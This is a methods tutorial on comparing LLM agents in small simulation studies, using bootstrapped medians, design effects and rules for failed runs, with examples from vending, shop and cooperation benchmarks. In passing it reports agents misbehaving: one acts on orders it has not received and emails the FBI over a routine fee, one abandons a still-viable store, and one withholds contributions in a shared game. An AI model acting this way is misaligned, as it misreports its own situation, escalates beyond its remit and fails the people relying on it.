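# Comparing LLM agents in small simulation studies with bootstrapped medians and confidence intervals

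## What a small agent simulation study measures, and why repeated runs disagree

A large language model (LLM) generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, and software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. Researchers now test agents by having them act in a simulated business, game or society for weeks or years of simulated time. A small agent simulation study compares several models, prompts or agent designs this way, running each only a handful of times. It usually reports a ranking, with a typical outcome for each (often the median) and a range around it to show how much chance may have contributed.

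A *run* is one complete simulation, launched separately and ending in a final score. Some papers call it an "episode" or "trial". A *configuration* is everything the researchers hold fixed across repeated runs: the model, the prompt, the tools, the settings and the scaffold, which is the software around the model that manages its loop and memory. Researchers who compare two models are therefore always comparing two configurations.

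The business version of this design goes back to *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave an agent $500 to run a vending machine and charged it a fee of $2 a day. The agent looks up products, emails wholesalers, restocks, sets prices and collects the cash. A second language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a demand formula with some random noise determines each day's sales. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The score reduces hundreds of small decisions to one dollar figure, net worth, which is the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

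Games and simulated societies have the same structure. In a resource-sharing game, for instance, several agents draw on a common stock that regrows only if they leave enough of it behind. The score might be the total harvest or the number of rounds the stock lasts. Each run yields one score, however many rounds the agents play.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the vending study, averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human who played once. Sonnet's worst run finished at $476, below the opening balance. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it acted as though its orders had arrived before they had, failed to stock the machine, sent an email saying the business was closing, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee. The runner-up, o3-mini, averaged only $907 but increased its net worth in four of its five runs,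 compared with three for Sonnet. A study with a single run of each model could easily have ranked them in the other order.

### Why studies use so few runs

Length is one reason repeated runs disagree. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) put the length of a run at about 500 to 6,000 agent actions across six business benchmarks. Most of the vending runs used around 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

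Money also limits the number of runs. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain of six firms, each with its own agent, and a 90-day run costs an average of $124 in fees to the model providers. The main comparison covers eight models with three runs each, which comes to about $3,000 at that average. Ten runs each would have cost nearly $10,000, not counting the paper's other experiments.

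Three to five runs is the norm. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated online shop under two scaffolds, with three runs for each combination of model and scaffold, for a total of 48 runs of 365 simulated days each. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each, for a total of 90 runs, and call five "a small sample". *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put eleven models in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months, in a benchmark named EnterpriseArena, and reports averages over five runs.

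*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a study of cooperation among simulated players, ran only one simulation per condition for most tests because of computing costs, so those tests cannot show how much a second run would have differed. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) did unusually many runs in *Business Arena*, testing 15 models ten times each in a simulated cross-border wholesale shop. All the runs used the same world seed, a number that fixes the simulator's own random events, such as demand shocks, but not what the model writes.

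### How far apart identical runs land

A few runs are enough when runs of the same configuration give nearly the same result, but this happens only occasionally. Shi and colleagues measure the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average) divided by the average. It was 3.3% across three year-long runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the simpler of their two scaffolds, so those runs were almost identical. It was 55.1% for Qwen3.7-Max with the richer scaffold, which adds planning, memory and code execution. This configuration also had the highest average of all sixteen, but with only three widely scattered runs, it is hard to tell whether it is really the best shopkeeper.

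Scores vary most between runs in simulations that can end in ruin. In EnterpriseArena, a company that runs out of cash scores zero, and only 16% of runs reached the final month. GLM-5 has an average score of $29.2 million with a standard deviation of $65.2 million. One of its five runs survived, and a single score near $146 million with four zeros produces those figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a reported survival rate of 50%, which is impossible with five runs. Its average and standard deviation would fit two runs, one of them a failure, so the number of runs behind an average is worth checking even when a paper states it.

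Repeated runs can disagree even when the simulated market stays nearly the same, because the agent behaves differently each time. In the market Fan and colleagues designed, fixed rules govern what customers buy and what suppliers charge, and only the wording of the suppliers' messages varies between runs. They infer that a difference in outcome belongs to "the agent policy rather than to chance". That is right about the market, but chance also affects what the agent does. Qwen3.7-Max started every run with ¥100,000 and finished its five runs with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790, a 57-fold range. Its worst run ended below every run of its predecessor, Qwen3.6-Plus, although its average was more than three times as high. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average in the study but went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before it had received any sales revenue.

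### Where the differences come from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace the variation upwards from the single token. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidates, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much of the probability goes to the top-scoring candidates. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. The decoder, the part of the software that picks the token, draws one at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text. The computation then repeats with the longer text. With a vocabulary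 of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so two runs can diverge in many ways.

The decoder draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator. A researcher can reproduce the same text by fixing the generator's starting state, provided the model, input and hardware behaviour are also identical. The researcher can also set the temperature to 0, which by convention means that the decoder always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one. However, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial LLM services are still not deterministic at temperature 0.

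The reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. A machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the order changes between runs because providers process requests from many users in batches. The batch size depends on who else is using the service, and graphics processors (GPUs) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can swap two candidate tokens that have nearly equal scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of the GPUs has a similar effect.

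Engineers can prevent this by rewriting the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab did so and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeats. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that a later version by another team reduced it by about 34%. Researchers can generally make this change only if they host the model themselves, whereas most business benchmarks rent the leading models through a provider.

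The simulated world can also add randomness. MerchantBench draws customer orders and supplier failures at random, and EnterpriseArena applies new noise to every run. In CoffeeBench, the evaluated firm trades with five other firms run by LLM agents, whose tokens are also sampled.

Most differences in wording between runs are harmless, but the runs can diverge further once one of these differences changes an action. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent as a cycle in which the current state leads to a text, the text to an action, the action to an observation, and the observation to a new state. Once two runs take different actions, they receive different observations, so the model's next input differs, and so do all the probabilities computed from it. When the agent runs a business, differences also grow because money lost in the first month cannot buy stock in the second. Pan and colleagues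 likewise observe that early decisions let small differences compound.

An agent can also keep acting on a mistaken belief long after forming it. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not be saved and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows, although it still had feasible moves.

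### Evidence from repeated coding runs

The most thorough measurement of run-to-run variation comes from programming. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which an agent must fix a reported fault and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into twelve configurations and ran each one ten times. Each run was one pass through all 500 tasks, scored by the percentage solved. This produced 60,000 trajectories, each the full record of an agent's work on one task.

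Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and the worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The model Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds, for example, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. Papers often announce improvements of two or three points on the strength of one run each, and Bjarnason and colleagues point out that such a gain may be nothing more than a lucky draw. (They also calculate how many runs it would take to detect a given improvement.)

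These gaps are smaller than the 57-fold range in a simulated shop, but each coding score is already an average over 500 tasks. If luck affects each task independently, averaging over 500 tasks reduces the noise by a factor of about 22, the square root of 500. The score for a run of a simulated business comes from a single trajectory, so its noise is not reduced in this way.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make results more repeatable. Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and fell in none, though ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes agents noisier. It can make them perform worse. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average score dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%. A researcher who lowers the temperature to get repeatable results may therefore measure a weaker agent without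 making the results more repeatable.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs on the same task first differ early, within about the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was the fifth token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth and the 32nd. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) therefore delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens, in trajectories that run to many hundreds or thousands.

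A small difference in wording can change whether a run succeeds. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to a class in Django, a widely used web framework. Their first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but at token 94 one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched one file and found the right place to work, but it inserted the method in the wrong position and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

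Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences. The business results make that plausible, but the coding data do not test it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's three nearly identical years in MerchantBench are a counterexample. An early difference has more time to grow in a long run, but whether it does seems to depend on how well the agent recovers. The amount of noise therefore varies between configurations and has to be estimated from repeated runs.

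### Three invented shops

The following data set is invented. Three configurations, A, B and C, each run the same simulated shop five times. The table gives the final balances in thousands of dollars, sorted from lowest to highest.

| Configuration | Five final balances | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 41, 52, 60, 143 | 52 |
| B | 48, 66, 71, 83, 95 | 71 |
| C | 88, 97, 104, 120, 131 | 104 |

The median is the middle value of the sorted runs, and researchers like it partly because one extreme run has little effect on it. C ranks first by median, B second and A last. But A also produced the best of the fifteen runs. A researcher who ran each configuration only once might have got 143 from A and 48 from B, and concluded that A was three times as good at running the shop.

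The median of five runs is more reliable than a single run, but it would still vary if the study were repeated. If another team did five fresh runs of each configuration, A's median would probably not be 52 again; it might be 44 or 63. The *sampling distribution* of the median is the pattern of values it would take over many repetitions of the entire study. A's medians would vary less than its single runs, which range from 4 to 143, because at least three of the five runs must be unusually high (or unusually low) for the median to be so too.

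The teams want to know A's true median, the one it would show over an unlimited number of runs. A *confidence interval* is a range that a team computes from its own runs, using a procedure meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. That percentage describes how often the procedure should succeed across studies. If a hundred teams each compute a 95% interval and the method works as intended, about 95 of the intervals will contain A's true median, but no team can tell from its own data whether its interval does.

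Running a thousand studies at $124 a run would be too expensive, so the *bootstrap* uses computation instead. It treats the existing runs as representative of all the runs the configuration could produce, generates many imitation studies from them, and records how much the median varies across those studies. This takes seconds, requires no new simulations, and does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve, which scores like A's clearly do not.

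A small study can miss rare outcomes. If a configuration goes bankrupt in one run out of ten, a five-run study will contain no bankruptcies 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and resampling those runs cannot recover the missing outcome. Some researchers therefore don't compute confidence intervals from so few runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on operations research problems, repeated one configuration three times and reported the standard deviations as a description of the spread, not as confidence intervals.

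## Deciding what counts as one independent observation

A bootstrap draws observations with replacement, and the width of its interval depends on what counts as one observation, called the *resampling unit*. This should be the smallest unit whose results are independent, meaning that for a given configuration, knowing one result doesn't help predict another.

Separately launched runs are normally independent, but the days within a run are not, because each day's bank balance depends heavily on the previous day's. If shop A's five runs each lasted a year, they would produce 1,825 daily balances. Resampling these individually would give a very narrow interval, even though A's final balances range from 4 to 143.

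An agent's successive commands aren't independent either. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents that had to archive files without touching locked ones, and measured the share of attempted moves and deletions that hit a locked file. An agent that has lost track of a lock may repeat its mistake a few commands later. The paper therefore resamples whole episodes, which keeps each episode's violations and attempts together.

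### Agents that share a simulation

Agents are easily mistaken for independent observations because they look like the participants in an experiment. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play a ten-round game for six players. Each player starts with 40 units and decides every round whether to add nothing, two units or four units to a shared pool. The group's target is a total of 120 units. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a set probability.

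Huynh and colleagues count each game as one observation because the seats in a game share a history and a lottery. Each experimental condition therefore has ten observations, although its ten games include 60 seats and 600 separate contributions, and the bootstrap draws whole games. One seat's final move could decide whether the other five kept their savings. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually contributes nothing in the last round.

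A short formula gives the cost of ignoring this. Suppose that a run has m agents, that each agent's score has variance σ², and that the scores of any two agents in the same run have correlation r. The variance of the run's average score is

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first factor is the variance an analyst would calculate by assuming that the agents are independent. The second is the *design effect*, the ratio of the true variance to that naive figure. The two variances differ because each agent contributes its own variance plus a covariance with each of the m − 1 others.

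With ten agents per run and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. This multiplies the variance, so the standard error is √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times the naive figure, and an interval of ±10 should be about ±23. Five such runs contain 50 agents but carry as much information about the average as about nine independent ones. Adding agents to each run hardly helps, because at this correlation a run never carries more information than 1/r = 2 independent agents.

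The correlation can also be negative. If ten agents divide a fixed harvest, a larger share for one leaves less for the others, and the average is the same in every run however unequal the shares are. Pooling the agents would then make the interval for the average too wide.

In practice, the analyst can average the agents' scores within each run and resample the runs without knowing r, because each run's average already includes any effects its agents share.

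The cooperation study *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* shows both ways of resampling. Its main network is a grid of 625 players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Most conditions had only one simulation, so the researchers resampled players from it with replacement. On the grid, players repeated their previous choice in 57.9% of rounds, with a 95% interval from 57.3% to 58.6%. The interval describes how much this average depends on which of the 625 players are drawn, and the same data can show how much the players differ. But the interval doesn't indicate what average a second simulation would produce, because all the players took part in the same sequence of events. Most players on the grid never meet, so r may be very small. With 625 players, though, even an r of 0.01 gives a design effect of 7.2, which would make the correct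 interval 2.7 times as wide.

For conditions with several simulations, the researchers used a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws runs with replacement, then draws agents with replacement within each chosen run, and recalculates the result. Twenty runs gave consistent curves for how players respond to their neighbours, with narrow intervals, so one simulation was apparently enough to show that pattern, though the researchers could establish this only by running the other nineteen. If every agent already counts towards a run's score, drawing only whole runs is simpler and more accurate. The differences between runs already include the random variation among agents, so the second draw makes the interval slightly too wide.

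Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, planned from the start to treat each whole simulation as one observation. They ran 30 separate simulations of an online technology forum, each covering 30 days, and compared the results with 30 non-overlapping 30-day periods from the real forum. Each period also counts as one observation, even though hundreds of users are active in it. According to reviews they cite, nearly all earlier studies of this kind report a single run.

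Business simulations with several firms can avoid dependent observations within a run by scoring only one firm. Sugiura and colleagues score only the net income of the coffee firm that the tested model runs, and a fixed background model runs the other five firms. Each run then yields one number, and the background model is part of the configuration.

*CEO Arena* (2026) instead scores all eight companies competing in each market. Nine line-ups, each run with three world seeds, give 27 markets and 216 company outcomes. Because companies in the same market compete with one another, the number of independent simulations is 27. Each model has 24 outcomes, all from different markets, but those markets use only three world seeds and largely the same rivals.

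### One world or many

Even separately launched runs share simulated events if they use the same world seed. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, every model faces the same year of promotions, natural disasters and supply shocks in all five of its runs. Repeating the runs shows how consistently a model handles that year, but not how it would do in a different one. For example, a model that tends to stock heaters will appear skilled if the simulated winter is cold.

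Han and colleagues' simulator adds new noise to every run, so their averages cover a range of conditions. But the spread between runs reflects both the agent's randomness and the simulator's noise.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a shop's final balance, in thousands of dollars, varies between worlds with a standard deviation of 20, and the agent's own randomness adds variation with a standard deviation of 30. If n runs are divided equally among S worlds, their average estimates performance across all worlds with a variance of 400/S + 900/n. The table applies this formula to ten runs.

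| How the ten runs are divided | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| Ten runs in one world | 22.1 |
| Two runs in each of five worlds | 13.0 |
| One run in each of ten worlds | 11.4 |

An analyst with ten runs in one world would estimate a standard error of 9.5 (30/√10), not 22.1, because the runs differ only through the agent's randomness. That estimate is correct for this one world but far too small for worlds in general. More runs in the same world would not fix this, because the term 400/S shrinks only when S grows.

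This is the design effect again, with runs clustered in worlds instead of agents clustered in runs. The correlation between two runs in the same world is 400/1,300, or about 0.31, so ten runs in one world have a design effect of about 3.8. If a study has several runs in each of several worlds and the claim is about worlds in general, the bootstrap resamples whole worlds, each with all its runs. *CEO Arena* has only three worlds, so it has only three observations for such a claim.

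One run per world gives the smallest error, but it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from the worlds and how much from the agent. Two runs per world make it possible to separate them, with slightly less precision. A single world is reasonable when the claim is limited to that world, such as a claim that a new scaffold beats an old one on a fixed benchmark. Pan and colleagues used one world seed to compare models but ten for most of their tests of scripted strategies.

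A study that uses several seeds still needs repeats. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) had four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier in a supply chain. It reports a *bullwhip ratio* for each company, which is the variance of the company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A high ratio means that the company turned small changes in demand into large swings in its orders. Amar ran GPT-6 Luna on three demand seeds in a scenario with a fire at the supplier, then repeated all three games with the same seeds, prompts and settings. No calls to the model failed in either set. The factory's ratios were as follows.

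| Demand seed | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 |
| Average | 59.5 | 99.4 |

With seed 2, the same model facing the same customers produced a ratio 16 times as high the second time. The effect of the fire also changed. In the first set, the fire made almost no difference to the factory's average ratio (59.5 with it and 63.6 without), although some calls had failed in the games without a fire. In the second set, the average was about six times as high with the fire (99.4 compared with 17.1). In both sets, the two rerun models amplified demand more than a script that passed on the orders it received. With one run per seed and only three seeds, Amar could not have known which findings would hold in a rerun.

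### Giving every configuration the same worlds

A study should run every configuration in the same set of worlds, which statisticians call a *crossed* design. If configuration A ran with seeds 1 to 5 and B with seeds 6 to 10, B might score higher because its worlds were easier.

Crossing also lets researchers pair the runs, comparing A's result in world 3 with B's result in world 3. Any effect the world has on both shops equally then cancels out. In the invented example, the difference between two runs in unrelated worlds has a variance of 2 × 1,300 = 2,600. If the world affects both shops equally, pairing reduces this to 2 × 900 = 1,800. Analysts get this benefit only if they work with the differences within pairs. The benefit is smaller when the agents' own randomness dominates, as it seems to in Amar's supply chain, but sharing seeds requires no extra runs.

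Pairing runs by seed works only if the simulator is designed so that a seed produces the same outside events whatever the agent does. Many simulators don't do this because they draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If one agent places an extra order and the simulator uses a random number to decide its delivery date, every later demand shock changes. A simulator can avoid this by keeping separate sequences for demand, deliveries and other events, and by tying each number to a particular day.

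The researchers must also record which runs share a seed. Nobody can pair the runs of the three invented shops, because their balances are sorted from lowest to highest. A's 4 and B's 48 come first only because they are the lowest, so matching runs by rank would create a relationship that isn't in the data. Mouseli and Moayedi's design allows pairing because episode 17, for example, starts from the same arrangement of files and locks in every condition.

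Runs made around the same time may also form a hidden cluster. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks and found that 25.3% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In a second campaign with the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, 23 (46.0%) moved, whereas a random selection of 50 should have contained about 13 unstable tasks. The paper does not identify the cause, but a change in the provider's service between the campaigns is one possibility. A team that runs all of configuration A one week and all of configuration B the next could mistake such a change for a difference between the configurations. Launching the runs in random order guards against this.

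### What resampling runs leaves out

Every run of a configuration uses the same prompt, so the spread between runs doesn't show how a different prompt would have changed the results. In social simulations, changing the prompt can affect results more than run-to-run noise does.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They gave the agents a persona that wanted to maximise its own payoff, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They ran each version 30 times and counted each run as one observation. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was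 about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A researcher who had used only the paragraph would have had 30 independent runs and a correctly calculated interval, but no sign of that gap in the data. Testing DeepSeek-V3.2 as a second model might not have helped either.

Other design choices mattered less. Changing how the agents saw the game's history usually shifted cooperation by less than ten points. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. Increasing each agent's feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interaction between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. Memory length and the probability of an agent being active in a given round had no significant effect.

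Huynh and colleagues found similarly uneven effects in the shared-pool game. Two rewordings of the prompt barely changed four models' contributions, but one of them lowered Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split nearly doubled Qwen3-235B's contribution, from 18.4 to 34.7.

Researchers should choose how much variation to test based on the claim they want to make, because it is hard to predict which model will react to which change. Repeated runs of one prompt are enough for a claim about that prompt. A claim that one model is more cooperative than another needs several reasonable prompts, each run with both models, just as a claim about markets in general needs several worlds. Ye and colleagues separate changes to the social situation, such as who is connected to whom, from changes that should be irrelevant, such as formatting.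 If a result depends on the social situation, the researcher can limit the claim to the situations where it holds, but a result that depends on formatting may provide little evidence about social behaviour.

### Runs that fail

Shop A's worst run ended with a balance of 4. Suppose the researcher sees in the log that the agent did nothing for several weeks and decides to exclude the run. A's median rises from 52 to 56, which still ranks last, but its mean rises from 60 to 74, which puts it ahead of B's 72.6. Almost any terrible run contains something that looks like a malfunction, so a researcher who decides after seeing the scores can nearly always find a reason to drop one. Researchers therefore need to write down the rules for excluding runs before launching the first one.

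The basic distinction is whether the experiment or the agent failed. Sediqin and colleagues classify each failed run by its termination record, log and usage counters. They exclude runs that failed because credit ran out, the sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works on) stopped working or the agent never made a tool call, and keep the rest.

Single failed calls within a run are easier to miss. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 calls failed, as did 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. The software treated each failure as an order of zero and logged it as a broken rule, which inflated both the bullwhip ratio and the count of violations. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, the software records "cooperate", the behaviour the study measures, after ten failed attempts, though the researchers saw no such formatting failures with their main model.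 No default action is neutral, so a study should report how often the software used one.

The causes of failure also differed. Luna's calls failed because the experiment exceeded a limit of 20 requests a minute, which has nothing to do with Luna's ability. After Amar raised the limit on output, DeepSeek still failed seven times, each time using all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without giving an answer. It is better to treat these as the model's own failures, since a business using the model with the same limit would have the same problem. The following rules might work.

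| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Provider outage, exhausted credit or crashed sandbox | Resume from a saved state, or rerun with the same seed, and report how often this happened |
| Agent reaches its limit on turns, tokens or time | Keep the run, because the limit is part of the configuration |
| Model gives no usable answer | Keep the run and report the number of failed calls |
| Bankruptcy | Keep the run at the score the simulation's rules give it, and report the rate |

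Researchers can report results with and without borderline cases. When an agent in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment used up its token budget while still reasoning, the software cut the reasoning off and asked for a command. This happened in 2.0% to 6.9% of reasoning turns in the main runs. Mouseli and Moayedi kept those turns in the analysis and found that excluding them did not change the effects.

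Replacing runs interrupted by outages can bias the results, because long runs are more likely to be interrupted than short ones. Suppose that 40% of a model's runs go bankrupt on day 17 and the rest last the full year, and that an outage has a 0.1% chance of ending a run on any simulated day. A run that would last the year has a 31% chance of being interrupted, compared with 1.7% for one that would go bankrupt. If the researchers replace every interrupted run with a fresh one, they will mostly discard runs that would have lasted the year, and the bankruptcy rate in the final data will be about 49%.

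Resuming an interrupted run from a saved state avoids this. Pan and colleagues built a tool that restores the agent's context, its files and the exact state of the market together. They use it to compare different decisions from the same point, but it could also resume an interrupted run. Several continuations from one saved state share everything that happened before it, so they do not count as separate runs.

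Bankrupt runs belong in the data because avoiding bankruptcy is part of the task. Fan and colleagues include these runs in each model's average and show the number of bankruptcies beside it, and *CEO Arena* reports a bankruptcy rate for each model. Dropping these runs would mean judging a model that bets everything on its first order only by the runs where the bet paid off.

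## Choosing between the median, the mean and other summaries

The median describes a typical run, since half of all runs finish above the true median and half below. The mean is the average payoff over many runs, so it matters most to someone who will collect the total. A failure rate gives the chance that a run ends in collapse. The summaries below assume that each of the three invented shops opened with 50.

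| Configuration | Median | Mean | Runs ending below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 60 | 2 of 5 |
| B | 71 | 72.6 | 1 of 5 |
| C | 104 | 108 | 0 of 5 |

A's best run, 143, raises its mean to 60. If that run had finished at 61, the mean would be 43.6 and the median would still be 52.

Here all three summaries give the same order, but they could differ. If A's best run had reached 243, its mean would be 80, ahead of B's 72.6, but its median would still be 19 below B's. A would then be the better choice for someone opening a hundred shops and pooling the profits, provided that one run in five does end that well, while B would probably be better for someone opening a single shop.

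A study can report more than one summary. Pan and colleagues rank models by mean final net worth and also count how many of each model's ten runs ended at or above the $80,000 starting capital. Researchers should fix such a threshold before launching the runs, because a small change in it can change the count. B, for example, has one failure at a threshold of 50 and none at 45.

### What the median protects against

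Medians are common in studies of agents that rewrite their own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) ran each method five times and reported medians with 95% bootstrap intervals. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol for a system in which agents share records of which code changes helped and which hurt. One of its tasks was to judge the risk of misstatements in company accounts. The table gives the error in each run, where lower is better.

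| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.309 | 0.366 | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.357 |
| MetaShare | 0.342 | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.305 | 0.312 |

The baseline had one unusually lucky run and MetaShare had one unusually poor run, so MetaShare leads by 0.064 on medians but only 0.045 on means. Bhutani and colleagues use medians elsewhere but report the mean for this measure, saying it gives the more conservative comparison. They attribute the difference between the two leads entirely to the baseline's lucky run, but MetaShare's poor run accounts for about a third of it.

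Their choice made their system look less impressive, and they disclosed it. But a team that picks its summary after seeing the scores could pick the one that shows the larger gap, so the choice belongs in the plan, next to the rules for excluding runs.

The median also works when some runs hit a limit. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when software deletes parts of a coding agent's history to save tokens. The agents attempted 100 programming tasks, with each run limited to 200 turns. Run length and cost had long tails, so the paper summarised both with medians.

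In one configuration, the software deleted all but the most recent tool outputs. The median run was 73% longer than the baseline, and 29 of the 100 runs hit the 200-turn limit. How long those 29 would have lasted doesn't affect the median, because they belong in the upper half at any length past the limit. When the software also deleted the older reasoning, 92 runs hit the limit, including the median run. The true median is therefore known only to be at least 200 turns, and the results table shows a dash instead of a number. These are medians across tasks, but the same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one simulation.

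A mean, by contrast, depends on where the researchers set the limit. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show this in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned by trial and error to drive an underpowered car up a hill, using the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per attempt. The shorter limits cut off the worst attempts, which made the average look better and the runs look more consistent.

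However, the median is a poor guide for budgeting. If 90 runs cost $1 each and 10 cost $50 each, the median cost is $1, but the total is $590. The mean, $5.90 per run, is the right figure for budgeting another hundred runs.

### What the median costs

When scores follow a normal distribution, the median is a less precise estimate than the mean. In large samples, its variance is about 1.57 times the mean's, so a study needs about 157 runs to estimate the median as precisely as it could estimate the mean with 100. The ratio is slightly smaller in small studies: 1.35 with three runs, 1.43 with five and 1.38 with ten. The median of five normally distributed runs is therefore about as precise as the mean of three and a half.

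The figure of 1.57 comes from a formula for the variance of the median in large samples:

variance of the median ≈ 1 / (4 n f²)

Here n is the number of runs and f is the probability density at the true median, which is higher when runs cluster more tightly around it. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, f is 1/(σ√(2π)), and the formula gives a variance of (π/2) × σ²/n for the median. The variance of the mean is σ²/n, so the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times as large.

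When scores have heavy tails, the median becomes more precise than the mean. Suppose that nine runs in ten come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth comes from one with the same centre but a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the mean is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100)/n = 10.9/n. The runs with the larger spread hardly change the density at the centre, so the variance of the median is only about 1.9/n. The mean would need almost six times as many runs to be as precise. With five runs, a researcher can't tell from the data alone whether the tails are heavy, but knowledge of the simulator helps. Scores that compound, such as the balance of a business that reinvests its profits, are more likely to have a long upper tail than scores that average many small tasks.

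The median's second drawback is that it doesn't reflect how bad the bad runs are. If shop A's worst run had ended 500 in debt instead of at 4, its median would still be 52, but its mean would be about −41. The same applies to unusually good runs. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), which tests how well agents improve the way software projects are run, uses the mean as its main figure partly because a median can hide a few very valuable improvements. The median's robustness helps when an extreme score is a measurement error, but not when the agent really lost the money.

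### When runs either succeed or fail

The median works worst when runs fall into two groups with nothing in between. Suppose a run ends near 100 with probability 0.6 and at 0 otherwise. The median of five runs is near 100 if at least three succeed, which has the probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

About 68% of five-run studies would report a median near 100, and the other 32% would report 0. If two teams each ran the same configuration five times, there is a 43% chance that one would report a median near 100 and the other 0. It would take about 65 runs per study for 95% of studies to report a median near 100. With an even number of runs, the median can also be a score that no run ever produces. In 35% of four-run studies, two runs succeed and two fail, so the median is 50.

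The formula above shows the same problem. If almost no runs end near the middle, f is close to zero and the variance of the median is very large.

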